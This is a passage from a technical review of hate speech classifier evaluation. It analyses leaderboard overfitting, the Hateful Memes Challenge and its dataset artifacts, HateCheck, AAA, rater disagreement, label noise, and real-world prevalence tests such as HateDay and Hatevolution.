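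This explanation fits the facts best, though it rests largely on one participant's experience. A non-random split between the public and private test sets would produce much the same results, and Roelofs and colleagues found two Kaggle contests with such splits. The participant's own final entry gave equal weight to three transformers and one linear model. The linear model raised the private score slightly, and without it the entry would have finished more than ten places lower. So linear models did help, though less than their public scores indicated. One could settle the matter by taking the private scores of each team's first few submissions, made before it had much feedback, and checking whether linear models lost as much there as they did among the final entries.

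The places also don't show how many points any team gained or lost. If the private scores of the 2,302 teams had a standard deviation of half a point, the top 50 would average only 1.2 points more than the typical team. A modest shift in public scores could have hidden that advantage. In 2018, a similar number of places corresponded to about a quarter of a point of AUC.

Bönisch and Losaria found that, across all Kaggle contests, the average absolute difference between public and private scores was typically 5 to 10 percent of the range of public scores. This figure is of little use for judging adaptive overfitting, because a private set that was easier for everyone would raise it just as much as false gains would. They also describe a sales forecasting contest in which some teams rose 1,000 to 5,000 places. The private test data covered a later period, and many leaders had multiplied their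 forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 to match a rising trend that did not continue. The changes in rank resembled those in the severity contest, but were due in large part to distribution shift.

### The Hateful Memes Challenge

Facebook, now Meta, ran a contest in 2020 on hateful memes, using images with a short text on top. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "love the way you smell today", which is a compliment over a picture of roses and an insult over a picture of a skunk. To force systems to use both text and image, annotators made "benign confounders", which are copies of a hateful meme with either the image or the text replaced so that the meme is no longer hateful.

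The Hateful Memes contest had two phases. In the first, entrants could submit once a day and see their AUC on 1,000 "seen" test memes. In the second, they got 2,000 "unseen" memes and three submissions in total. DrivenData, which hosted the contest, counted only the second phase for prizes. Facebook launched the contest in May and the second phase ended in October, so a diligent team could have made well over 100 submissions in the first phase. The three submissions in the second phase gave it almost no opportunity to adapt to the unseen set.

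The unseen memes are not a fresh sample from the same source, though. Lippe, Holla and colleagues (2020), in *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes*, describe what each set contains:

| | Seen test set | Unseen test set |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful through text and image together | 400 | 729 |
| Hateful through text or image alone | 100 | 0 |
| Benign confounders | 400 | 597 |
| Confounders aimed at VisualBERT's weaknesses | 0 | 674 |
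| Other harmless memes | 100 | 0 |

VisualBERT, a version of BERT that also processes images, was one of the organisers' baselines. A third of the unseen set therefore consists of memes designed to be difficult for one type of model, and the easiest hateful memes are missing. In the formula above, d is not zero and probably differs between models. The share of hateful memes also falls from 50 to 36 percent, so a program that flags nothing is right on 50 percent of the seen memes and 64 percent of the unseen ones. This affects a comparison in DrivenData's *Hateful Memes*, which contrasts the top five's accuracies of 70 to 75 percent on the unseen set with less than 65 percent for the best published baseline on the seen set. AUC does not depend on the class balance, and the top five had AUCs between 0.79 and 0.84.

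Lippe and colleagues came fourth and published scores from several stages of their work. Their system combined many versions of a model called UNITER, each trained on a different part of the training data. To decide how much weight each version got, they used an evolutionary algorithm, which kept the combinations of weights that scored best on the 500 development memes. With 512 combinations in each of 100 generations, it could test up to 51,200 of them. The table gives AUC multiplied by 100:

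| System | Development | Seen test | Unseen test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT baseline | 74.0 | 71.4 | |
| UNITER, one model | 78.0 | 74.7 | |
| UNITER, 10 models | 80.0 | 78.6 | |
| UNITER, 15 models | 80.7 | 79.1 | |
| UNITER, 30 models | 81.4 | 79.0 | |
| Ensemble 1 | 81.7 | 79.1 | 80.3 |
| Ensemble 2 | 81.8 | 79.1 | 80.4 |
| Final system | 77.4 | 79.1 | 80.5 |

The rows from 10 models to the second ensemble probably show adaptive overfitting. The development score rose by 1.8 points and the seen test score by only 0.5, so more than two thirds of this development gain did not carry over. Adding models meant fitting more weights to the same 500 memes. The changes are small compared with the noise, since a single AUC of 79 on the seen set has a standard error of about 1.4 points. But the systems share most of their components, so much of that noise cancels in comparisons between them.

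The false gain did not make the system worse, and it was small for a search over so many combinations. A weighted average of similar models has little freedom to fit individual memes. The final system's development score can't be compared with the others because the team had split the development memes between training and testing.

There is no sign that tuning on the seen set inflated its scores. All three of the team's final systems scored 1.2 to 1.5 points higher on the unseen set. The standard error of the difference between the two sets is about 1.8 points, so the rise could be chance. It could also come from better labels. *Classification of Multimodal Hate Speech* (Zhong, 2020) reports that about 10 percent of the labels changed between the phases. The baseline that scored 71.4 on the seen set in the first published results scores 75.4 in the current version of Kiela and colleagues'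 paper, probably because of such corrections. That 4-point change is larger than any false gain from tuning that one could reasonably look for here.

Velioglu and Rose (*Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches*, 2020) came third among the prize winners with 81.1 on the unseen set, half a point ahead of Lippe and colleagues in fourth. The standard error of one such score is 1.1 points, so the order of third and fourth place may well be luck. The gap of about 5 points between first and fifth is too large to be luck.

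### Linked memes in both test sets

Zhong reported a much higher AUC of 0.923 and an accuracy of 86.8 percent on the unseen set. Trained annotators had reached 84.7 percent accuracy on the seen set. Most of the improvement came from exploiting how the organisers had built the memes. A hateful meme often had two benign confounders, one with the same image and one with the same text. In such a group of three, only the hateful meme shares an image or text with both of the others, so anyone with all the test memes can find it by matching images and texts, without understanding either.

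This rule was right about 98 percent of the time on the development memes. Around 40 percent of the memes in the development and test sets were in groups of three, and another 10 percent were in pairs, usually one hateful and one not. Zhong used the rule to label the test groups, added them to the training data, and adjusted the predictions for pairs with a second rule. The rules raised AUC and accuracy by more than 13 percent.

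Zhong calls this the winning solution, but it is not among the five entries that Facebook and DrivenData recognised, the best of which had an AUC of 0.84. Zhong admits that the rules may be of little use in the real world. A platform has to judge one meme at a time, and people who post hateful memes don't also post two harmless variants.

This gain came from rules that exploit a dataset artifact. It is not adaptive overfitting, because the rules came from the training and development data and needed no feedback from the test set. Hiding the second test set gave no protection against the artifact, since the organisers had made both test sets in the same way. A system that scores as well on the hidden test set as on the visible one hasn't adapted much to the visible set, but it may still depend on an artifact that both sets share.

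### After the contest

The public download listed on Hugging Face now includes both test sets, so a score "on Hateful Memes" can refer to either. The baselines in Kiela and colleagues' paper are for the seen set, and the contest results are for the unseen one. Since the two sets contain different kinds of memes, a results table should not list scores on them in the same column.

The three-submission limit also no longer protects the unseen set. *The Hateful Memes Challenge Next Move* (2022) describes using a model to label additional memes as training data. The researchers scored the retrained model on the unseen test set. When the score did not improve, they reviewed the 822 memes the model had labelled hateful and kept 282 of them. They kept making adjustments like this until they believed no further improvement was possible.

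In doing so, they used the test set as a validation set. A few rounds of this on 2,000 memes probably raise the score by less than the standard error of 1.1 points, but the contest has no third set of memes to check this on.

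## Grading the same classifiers differently: HateCheck, AAA and rater disagreement

The hidden test set of the Hateful Memes contest could not expose an artifact it shared with the visible test set. Finding such weaknesses requires a different kind of grading. HateCheck replaces collected posts with hand-written sentences, AAA alters the posts in an existing dataset, and disagreement deconvolution keeps the posts but changes the labels.

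### HateCheck

For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) borrowed functional testing from software engineering, where testers check each thing a program should do with its own set of inputs. To decide what a hate speech classifier should do, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag counter-speech, meaning posts that oppose the hate they respond to, often by quoting it.

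HateCheck includes 29 of 59 candidate tests. It leaves out tests that needed images, other languages or the surrounding conversation, and tests where people disagree about the right answer, such as those on humour. Eighteen of the 29 tests contain hateful sentences, including threats, slurs and insults with altered spelling. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones.

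Most HateCheck sentences come from 460 templates with a slot for a slur or for one of seven groups, such as women, Muslims or disabled people. Five annotators checked each of the 3,901 sentences, and their agreement was very high (kappa = 0.93). For 22 sentences, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label. HateCheck excludes these and every other sentence from the same templates, leaving 3,728 sentences, of which 69 percent are hateful.

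They then tested two BERT classifiers, trained on Davidson's and Founta's tweets, and two commercial moderation tools, Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The BERT classifiers had macro F1 scores of 70.8 and 70.3 on their own test sets, and versions trained on the original labels matched the best published results. The table gives accuracy on HateCheck in percent:

| Test | Sentences | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
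|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated hate (harmless) | 133 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Reclaimed slurs (harmless) | 81 | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Counter-speech quoting hate (harmless) | 173 | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Counter-speech referring to hate (harmless) | 141 | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| Swearing without hate (harmless) | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| All hateful sentences | 2,563 | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
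| All harmless sentences | 1,165 | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| All sentences | 3,728 | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |

A program that flags everything would get 68.8 percent of all sentences right, more than either BERT classifier. Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of hateful and harmless sentences. The classifier trained on Davidson's tweets leads the one trained on Founta's by 3 percentage points, but it would trail by 1 if the two groups of sentences had equal weight.

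Scores on the two negation tests need to be read together. The first has 133 non-hateful sentences, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", made from 19 templates with seven groups each. Perspective wrongly flagged 128 of them and SiftNinja 5, so SiftNinja looks far better on this test alone. The second has hateful sentences that negate something positive, for example by stating that a group's lives do not matter. Perspective caught 96.4 percent of those and SiftNinja 2.9 percent. Averaged over the two tests, both tools score about 50 percent, the same as a coin toss. Perspective flagged almost everything and SiftNinja almost nothing, so neither showed any grasp of negation.

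The seven versions of a template are also not independent of each other. Perspective's accuracy was between 79.6 and 80.8 percent for every group, which suggests that swapping the group rarely changed its answer. If each template counts as one item, an accuracy of 60 percent on this test has a margin of error of 22 points, compared with 8 points for 133 independent sentences. A single HateCheck test is therefore too small to rank two classifiers that are ten points apart, though it can reveal a near-total failure.

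The BERT classifier trained on Davidson's tweets got all 47 sentences with three reclaimed anti-gay slurs wrong, but 32 of the 34 sentences with two other reclaimed slurs right. Davidson's raters probably put most tweets with those two words in the offensive class, which counted as harmless in training. The classifier seems to have learned how its dataset labels each word rather than whether a speaker is reclaiming it. It also got 35 percent of the template sentences about women right, compared with 69 to 74 percent for the other groups, although only the name of the group differed.

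### AAA

HateCheck gives every classifier the same sentences, so it may miss the artifacts of a particular training set. Calabrese, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2021), in *AAA*, build their test from the developer's own data instead. The name stands for Adversarial Attacks against Abuse, and the test alters posts in four ways:

| Alteration | Correct label afterwards |
|---|---|
| Quote an abusive post inside a tweet that doesn't endorse it | Harmless |
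| Add hashtags typical of abusive posts to a harmless post | Harmless |
| Put an abusive post in front of a harmless one | Abusive |
| Add hashtags typical of harmless posts to an abusive post | Abusive |

The AAA program chooses the hashtags by training a simple word-count model on the training set and taking the 100 words that best predict each class. It excludes words in a lexicon of hateful terms from the hashtags for harmless posts. For Waseem and Hovy's tweets, the hashtags typical of abuse include "#blonde" and "#muslim". A classifier that treats a topic as a sign of abuse will flag a harmless tweet when such hashtags are added.

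The AAA score is the geometric mean of the accuracies on the four sets of altered posts:

$$\text{AAA} = \sqrt[4]{a_1\,a_2\,a_3\,a_4}$$

A coin toss scores 50, and a program that flags everything or nothing scores 0. Calabrese and colleagues compared a support vector machine, a plain BERT classifier and a "debiased" BERT trained to rely less on 25 group names. They used an extended version of Waseem and Hovy's dataset, and Davidson's dataset with offensive tweets counted as abusive. F1 here is micro F1, which equals accuracy:

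| Dataset | Classifier | F1 | AAA | Quoted abuse | Harmless, with hashtags | Abuse placed first | Abusive, with hashtags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | Support vector machine | 82.2 | 46.5 | 51.9 | 59.5 | 45.5 | 33.3 |
| Waseem | Plain BERT | 84.4 | 50.9 | 35.2 | 60.3 | 61.9 | 51.3 |
| Waseem | Debiased BERT | 82.2 | 45.5 | 19.6 | 40.0 | 74.1 | 73.6 |
| Davidson | Support vector machine | 91.8 | 38.2 | 9.7 | 51.8 | 79.1 | 54.0 |
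| Davidson | Plain BERT | 95.8 | 35.5 | 4.1 | 41.5 | 96.9 | 95.6 |
| Davidson | Debiased BERT | 94.4 | 23.7 | 1.2 | 26.9 | 99.3 | 97.9 |

Only one of the six classifiers does better than random guessing on AAA. On Davidson's dataset, the support vector machine ranks last on F1 but first on AAA. This reversal depends on AAA's use of the geometric mean, which a single very low accuracy pulls down sharply. The arithmetic mean of the same four accuracies would be 59.5 for plain BERT, 56.3 for debiased BERT and 48.7 for the support vector machine, the same order as for F1.

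Accuracy on quoted abuse is also weak evidence that a classifier can distinguish quoted abuse from direct abuse. On Waseem's dataset, the support vector machine flagged 54.5 percent of the original abusive posts and 48.1 percent of the same posts when quoted. Plain BERT went from 69.0 to 64.8 percent, and debiased BERT from 82.2 to 80.4. Quoting made little difference to any of them, and the support vector machine did best on the quoted posts mainly because it had missed so many of the originals. Calabrese and colleagues describe such successes as the combination of two mistakes.

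The hashtags give clearer evidence of dataset artifacts. Adding hashtags typical of abuse reduced the share of Waseem's harmless tweets that the classifiers labeled harmless from 95 to 59 percent for the support vector machine, from 92 to 60 for plain BERT and from 82 to 40 for debiased BERT. Part of the drop comes from flawed test tweets. All three annotators approved only 87 percent of a sample of the altered tweets, mostly because "feminazi" was missing from the lexicon and so was added as a supposedly harmless hashtag.

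Debiased BERT lost the most, although its developers had trained it to avoid this sort of error. But when the hashtags came only from the 25 group names, it let through 57 percent of harmless tweets, compared with 50 percent for plain BERT. Calabrese and colleagues suspect that the debiasing made the classifier rely more on other words.

Classifiers can also differ on these tests even when their ordinary scores are the same. *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling* (2022) trained RoBERTa five times, changing only the random seed. Two versions with identical F1 scores were 12 points apart on AAA. Another two had the same F1 and similar AAA scores but were 20 points apart on HateCheck's test of attacks on individuals. That test has only 65 sentences in the original HateCheck, so chance could account for much of that gap.

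HateCheck and AAA sometimes give the same classifier very different scores. The three classifiers trained on Waseem's dataset got 91 to 92 percent of HateCheck's quoted counter-speech right, but only 20 to 52 percent of AAA's quoted posts. Calabrese and colleagues attribute the gap to a weakness of fixed test sentences. But the classifiers were trained on tweets about a cooking show, so they may have flagged few HateCheck sentences of any kind, as SiftNinja did, and scored well on the harmless ones for that reason. The comparison covers only harmless HateCheck sentences, so it can't show which explanation is right.

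### Scoring against individual raters

HateCheck and AAA both assume that each post has one correct label. But raters disagree about many real comments, and the test label is the majority's view. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examines what share of people would agree with a classifier's decisions. It uses Civil Comments, the dataset from Jigsaw's second contest, in which 4 to 10 people rated each comment.

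Scoring a classifier against every single rating would count raters' slips as opinions. Gordon and colleagues therefore estimate each rater's stable opinion, the label that person would choose most often if they rated the same comment many times. The dataset includes 100,696 repeat ratings, in which a rater saw a comment again. If a rating departs from the rater's stable opinion with probability p, two ratings of the same comment differ when exactly one of them departs from it. The rate of self-disagreement r is therefore

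$$r = 2p(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

Few raters saw the same comment often enough to estimate p for each person, so the researchers group comments by how divided the raters were. Where 55 to 60 percent of raters chose the same label, raters contradicted themselves 29.1 percent of the time, which gives a p of 0.176. For a comment that six raters call toxic and four call harmless, the estimated share of people with a stable opinion that it is toxic is

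$$\frac{0.6-0.176}{1-2(0.176)} \approx 0.65$$

A classifier that flags this comment gets full credit under majority labels, but about 35 percent of people would disagree with it. The researchers draw ten labels for each comment in these proportions and then compute the usual metrics. They tested an LSTM based on the most popular design on the contest's forum, and an "oracle" that always gives the majority label:

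| | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, majority labels | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
| LSTM, individual raters | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| Oracle, majority labels | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Oracle, individual raters | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |

The LSTM's AUC falls by 0.247, although the classifier and the comments are the same. The fall mostly reflects how much people disagree about toxicity. It is not a sign of overfitting, because the oracle learned nothing from the test set and its AUC falls by even more.

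A classifier could exceed the oracle's AUC of 0.734, although Gordon and colleagues describe the oracle's results as the highest any classifier could achieve. AUC depends on how a classifier orders the comments. The oracle outputs only yes or no, so it gives the same score to a comment that 40 percent of people find toxic and one that nobody does. A classifier could improve on this by ranking the first comment higher.

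The adjusted figures are also rough. The oracle's AUC is 0.806 when p is estimated in another way that doesn't need repeat ratings, and 0.697 with no correction for slips. The researchers checked their method on 577 comments that some raters had labelled at least three times, so that each of those raters' most frequent label was known. The correction removed only about a third of the error in AUC.

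Counting every rater equally is a choice. A follow-up paper, *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022), points out that majority voting overrides the labels of minority groups, and proposes that developers state whose views a classifier should follow.

### Label errors and the noise ceiling

Some labels are mistakes, and these limit the score a good classifier can reach. This limit is called the noise ceiling. If raters mislabelled 80 of 1,000 test posts, a classifier that judged every post correctly would score 92 percent, because it would disagree with the 80 wrong labels.

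To score higher, a classifier has to reproduce some of the errors, which is easy if they follow a pattern. Suppose 50 of the 80 are reclaimed slurs that raters labelled hateful, and the same raters labelled the training posts. A classifier that flags those 50 posts and judges everything else correctly scores 97 percent. Its true accuracy is 95 percent, but it scores 5 points higher than the perfect classifier. This gain comes from a dataset artifact, and it would persist on new posts labelled by the same raters.

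If the 80 labelling errors are scattered at random, no general rule can predict them. A classifier is also unlikely to match many of them by chance, because each of its mistakes has only an 8 percent chance of falling on a mislabelled post. A score well above 92 percent would then point to tuning on the test set, data leakage or contamination.

Scores just below the ceiling are harder to interpret. A classifier with a true accuracy of 95 percent makes 50 mistakes. If about four of these fall on mislabelled posts, as chance would predict, it scores 87.8 percent. A later system that scores 90.3 percent may have a true accuracy of 98 percent, or it may make as many mistakes as the first, with 16 or 17 of them on mislabelled posts. The higher score could therefore reflect either real progress or a closer match to the raters' errors.

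Some public datasets contain contradictory labels. In *On Analyzing Annotation Consistency in Online Abusive Behavior Datasets* (2020), Awal, Cao and colleagues found copies of the same retweet in Founta's dataset with different labels, in one case "hate" and "normal". A classifier that reads only the text must get at least one of the two wrong. Awal and colleagues report that more than 10 percent of the 99,999 tweets are retweets, most labelled inconsistently. But *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021) counted only 2,017 duplicates in the same dataset, which would limit the conflicts to a few percent of the tweets. Duplicates with matching labels can instead raise scores through data leakage, as the copied tweets did in Agrawal and Awekar's experiment.

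Awal and colleagues also looked for conflicting labels on tweets that were similar but not identical. They trained five classifiers on each of three datasets, took the tweets that most of the classifiers got wrong, and matched each to the tweet with the most similar wording. Of 3,112 such hateful tweets in Founta's dataset, only 370 were matched to a tweet that was also labelled hateful. This is weaker evidence of bad labels, because the tweets were chosen for being misclassified, and a classifier is especially likely to misjudge a tweet when similar ones have a different label, even if its own label is correct.

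### Artificial sentences and fixed targets

HateCheck's sentences average nine words, and most real posts are messier. The annotators could mark sentences as unrealistic, but they marked only 23 of the 3,901, and no two marked the same sentence. A realistic sentence may still be rare, and HateCheck doesn't estimate how often people negate or quote hate, so a platform can't use it to work out how many harmless posts a classifier would wrongly remove. Röttger and colleagues recommend using it alongside real posts, and warn that a pass shows only that one particular weakness is absent. It matters less that the sentences are simple when a classifier fails, since a classifier that can't handle a short, plain negation is unlikely to handle a complicated one.

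Developers can also tune their classifiers to HateCheck, because its sentences and labels are public. Röttger and colleagues suggest adding training examples that resemble the tests a classifier fails. This may well improve the classifier, but a second run on HateCheck would no longer be an independent check. Röttger (2023) makes a similar argument about choosing a classifier's cut-off to suit HateCheck in *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models*, and therefore keeps every cut-off at 50 percent.

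AAA is harder to memorise because it creates new posts from each dataset. But its program is public too, so a developer could train on posts altered in the same way. Writing new templates for either test would be an easy way to check whether a classifier had been tuned to it. A classifier that has learned to handle negation should do about as well on new sentences as on the published ones.

### How recent models score on HateCheck

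Language models tested in 2025 still had trouble with counter-speech. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) gave Llama-3, Mistral and Flan-T5 various definitions of hate speech and averaged the results. The models got 94, 77 and 85 percent of HateCheck's quoted counter-speech wrong, no better overall than the BERT classifiers and Perspective in 2020, which got 67 to 84 percent wrong. Llama-3 and Flan-T5 did much better than these three older systems on negated hate, getting 37 and 22 percent of the sentences wrong, compared with 87 to 96 percent.

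Versions of HateCheck in other languages don't always include the same tests. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs, one of the harder tests in English, so its overall scores aren't comparable with the English ones. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) covers languages of Southeast Asia and includes newer models. On seven of its eight tests of hateful Tamil sentences, Gemini got 93 to 100 percent right, OpenAI's o3 79 to 98 percent, and DeepSeek 29 to 79 percent. The eighth test, on slurs, may have as few as eight sentences, since every model's score on it is a multiple of one eighth. All eight tests contain only hateful sentences, so a model could score well by flagging too much.

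A model that ranks high on HateCheck may not rank high on other fixed benchmarks. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) ranked 20 models on HateCheck and three other hate speech benchmarks, and the average rank correlation between the rankings was only 0.36.

The models in these studies made many errors on HateCheck and differed widely from one another, so the benchmark was not saturated for them. The studies did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do much better. HateCheck's English sentences and labels have been online for more than five years, so a near-perfect score from one of those models could be due to contamination, and ruling that out would require new templates.

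## Tests on later posts and on a full day of Twitter

A platform runs its classifier on everything its users post, and almost all of that is harmless. Test sets contain far more hate. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) reports that several common ones are between 24 and 69 percent hateful, with HateCheck the highest. MetaHate, a collection of 36 datasets described in *Advancing Hate Speech Detection with Transformers* (Chapagain et al., 2025), is about 21 percent hateful. The lower share of hate in real posts can make a good score fall sharply, even if the language and the classifier stay the same.

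### How rare hate lowers precision

If a share π of posts is hateful, and a classifier catches a share r of them and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}$$

Take a classifier that catches 90 percent of hate and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless posts, and run it on two sets of 10,000 posts:

| | 30% hateful | 1% hateful |
|---|---|---|
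| Hateful posts caught | 2,700 of 3,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 350 of 7,000 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Precision | 89% | 15% |
| Macro F1 | 92 | 62 |

Macro F1 drops by 30 points, as much as in many cross-dataset tests, even though the classifier's error rates are the same and there is no overfitting. To keep its precision at 89 percent on the second set, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 12 of the 9,900 harmless posts. AUC would not change. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits Saito and Rehmsmeier with showing in 2015 that measures based on precision depend on how common the positive class is, while those based on the ROC curve do not.

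The rarity of hate can also reverse a ranking. A more cautious classifier that catches 60 percent of hate and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless posts scores an F1 for hate of 74 on the first set, against 89 for the other classifier. On the second set, it leads by 57 to 26. A leaderboard based on F1 and a test set with 30 percent hate would rank the wrong classifier first for most platforms, unless they adjusted the cut-offs.

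### A random sample of one day's tweets

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HATEDAY*, tested public classifiers on a realistic mix of posts. They started with all 375 million public tweets posted in a 24-hour period beginning on 21 September 2022. After removing retweets, they drew 12 random samples of 20,000 tweets each. Each sample covers either one language (English, Spanish, Portuguese, French, German, Turkish, Arabic or Indonesian) or one country whose users tweet mostly in English (the United States, India, Nigeria or Kenya). Three annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, and each tweet took the majority label.

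On average, 0.7 percent of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2 percent in Kenya to 1.7 percent in India. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones.

The team ran up to five of the most downloaded open classifiers for each language or country, Jigsaw's Perspective, and two language models with eight billion parameters each. They measured average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. Ranking posts at random gives an average precision equal to the share of hateful posts. The systems averaged 9.4 percent on HateDay, 40 percent on a sample of academic datasets and 87.2 percent on HateCheck.

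Tonneau and colleagues conclude that academic datasets greatly overestimate real-world performance. That is true of the precision a platform would see, but the three averages have very different chance baselines. Random ordering would score 69 percent on the English HateCheck and 0.7 percent on HateDay.

A rough calculation suggests that the rarity of hateful posts could explain the whole fall in average precision from 40 percent to 9.4 percent, even if the systems were no worse at telling hateful posts from harmless ones. The calculation assumes that a classifier's scores for hateful and harmless posts follow bell curves of equal width, and that its average precision is 40 percent on data that is 20 percent hateful, about the share in MetaHate. On data that is 0.7 percent hateful, the same classifier would get about 2 percent, which is lower than the real systems got. The calculation can't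 rule out other causes, because real scores don't follow exact bell curves and the 40 percent is an average over very different datasets.

There is direct evidence of other causes too. Offensive tweets made up about a third of the 50 tweets that the best classifier for each sample rated most hateful. Political hate was more common on Twitter than in academic datasets for two thirds of the languages and countries. Classifiers did better where the targets of hate in the academic datasets matched those on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76, based on only 12 samples).

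The same classifiers look more useful if people review what they flag. For most of the samples, people who reviewed the highest-scoring 10 percent of tweets would find 70 to 90 percent of the hateful ones. At that threshold, a classifier wrongly flags just under 10 percent of harmless tweets, which would be an unremarkable error rate on an academic dataset. If people reviewed only the top 1 percent, they would find 20 to 40 percent of the hateful tweets.

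A follow-up by Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, enlarged the sample to 540,000 tweets from the same day. It counted a tweet as hateful only if Twitter's policy at the time prohibited it. Unlike HateDay's definition, the policy did not protect political groups. The share of hateful tweets averaged 0.29 percent across the eight languages. No classifier had both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model released long after the tweets were posted, reached high recall only with very low precision.

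The 3.2 percent of tweets that the best older classifier for each language scored highest included about half of the hateful tweets. Only about one in 22 of those tweets would be hateful, so removing them automatically would delete far more harmless tweets than hateful ones. GPT-5.1 gave yes-or-no answers instead of scores, so the study doesn't show whether the model would rank tweets better than the older systems.

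### Do the leaders on old benchmarks also lead on real tweets?

HateDay includes separate scores for each system, which allow a comparison of rankings. These are the average precisions for the English systems, in percent:

| System | Academic datasets | HateCheck | HateDay, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on Dynabench | 55.3 | 98.7 | 4.2 |
| Perspective | 52.9 | 95.1 | 10.1 |
| BERT (DeHateBERT) | 48.7 | 75.0 | 7.2 |
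| BERT trained on HateXplain | 47.2 | 74.3 | 2.5 |
| BERTweet | 38.2 | 82.2 | 9.0 |
| IMSyPP | 21.7 | 65.9 | 0.6 |

Elsewhere the paper gives 58.9 for Perspective on the academic datasets, which would put it first there. The weakest system is last on all three tests. The RoBERTa classifier leads on HateCheck by more than three points but comes fourth on real tweets, while BERTweet rises from fifth on the academic datasets to second on real tweets.

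In other languages, system rankings on academic data and HateDay range from identical to largely reversed. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 1.0 for the four French systems, and 0.94 for both the six German systems and the six tested on Indian tweets. For the four Spanish systems it is −0.8, with Perspective last on academic data and first on HateDay. In Indonesian, an open classifier scores 90.2 on academic data against Perspective's 65.5, but only 3.5 against 11.1 on the day's tweets.

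Data leakage may explain some of these reversals. The academic sample is a random tenth of pooled public datasets, and the open classifiers were trained on public datasets of this kind. Some of them may therefore have been tested on posts from their own training data, an advantage Perspective probably lacked. Removing each classifier's training posts from the academic sample and ranking the systems again would show whether leakage contributed to the reversals.

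The HateDay rankings are also uncertain because the samples contain few hateful tweets. About 0.4 percent of the English tweets are hateful, or roughly 80 of the 20,000, and the Kenyan sample has only 31. Perspective scores 10.1 with a margin of error of 3.5 points, and BERTweet scores 9.0 with a margin of 3.9, so either could be the better system. Perspective's lead over the RoBERTa classifier is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

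### Hatevolution

Di Bonaventura and colleagues asked a similar question about changes in language over time. They ran 20 systems on two new tests and on four static benchmarks, including HateCheck. The systems were eleven small or medium-sized models from the FLAN-T5, FLAN-Alpaca and mT0 families, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and four versions of RoBERTa.

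The first test uses English Reddit posts from a Singaporean dataset, dated 2017 to 2022. The researchers computed macro F1 for each year and averaged the results. The second test uses 341 pairs of sentences that are identical except that the second sentence replaces one word with a neologism from 2020 to 2023, such as "doomscrolling". Since the meaning should stay the same, a good classifier gives both sentences the same label. The researchers counted how often the label flipped and how often a model stopped following the instructions, and also computed macro F1.

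They report rank correlations between static and time-sensitive tests that are mostly negative, and conclude that static benchmarks are unreliable predictors over time. However, ranking the 20 systems by the scores printed in the paper gives quite different correlations:

| Static benchmark | Dated posts, reported | Dated posts, from scores | Neologisms, reported | Neologisms, from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
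| HateCheck | −0.27 | 0.70 | −0.07 | 0.66 |
| Dynabench | −0.15 | 0.70 | −0.31 | 0.65 |
| HateXplain | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.19 | 0.68 |
| Implicit Hate | −0.28 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.57 |

The reported average agreement of 0.36 among the four static benchmarks has the same problem. Calculated from the scores, it is 0.89. The static benchmarks therefore do agree more with one another than with the new tests. But the two new tests correlate at only 0.65 with each other, so time isn't necessarily what separates them from the older benchmarks.

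Most of the disagreement between HateCheck and the dated posts comes from the four RoBERTa versions. Without them, the correlation rises from 0.70 to 0.87. Their developers trained them on successive rounds of Dynabench, for which people wrote posts designed to fool a classifier. The macro F1 scores are:

| Training | HateCheck | Dynabench | Dated posts | Neologisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 62.4 | 58.3 | 59.8 | 64.5 |
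| Round 2 | 83.0 | 70.2 | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Round 3 | 92.1 | 81.2 | 56.4 | 54.4 |
| Round 4 | 94.9 | 81.0 | 59.2 | 57.4 |

Over the four rounds, the HateCheck score rose by more than 32 points, but the score on real Reddit posts did not rise. This is the clearest case in these studies of benchmark gains that did not carry over. It fits the HateDay results, in which a RoBERTa classifier from the fourth round ranked first on HateCheck but fourth on English tweets. The most likely reason is that the training examples resemble HateCheck's sentences more than they resemble ordinary posts. Nothing suggests that anyone tuned these versions on HateCheck scores, so this is probably distribution shift rather than adaptive overfitting.

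### Separating age from other changes

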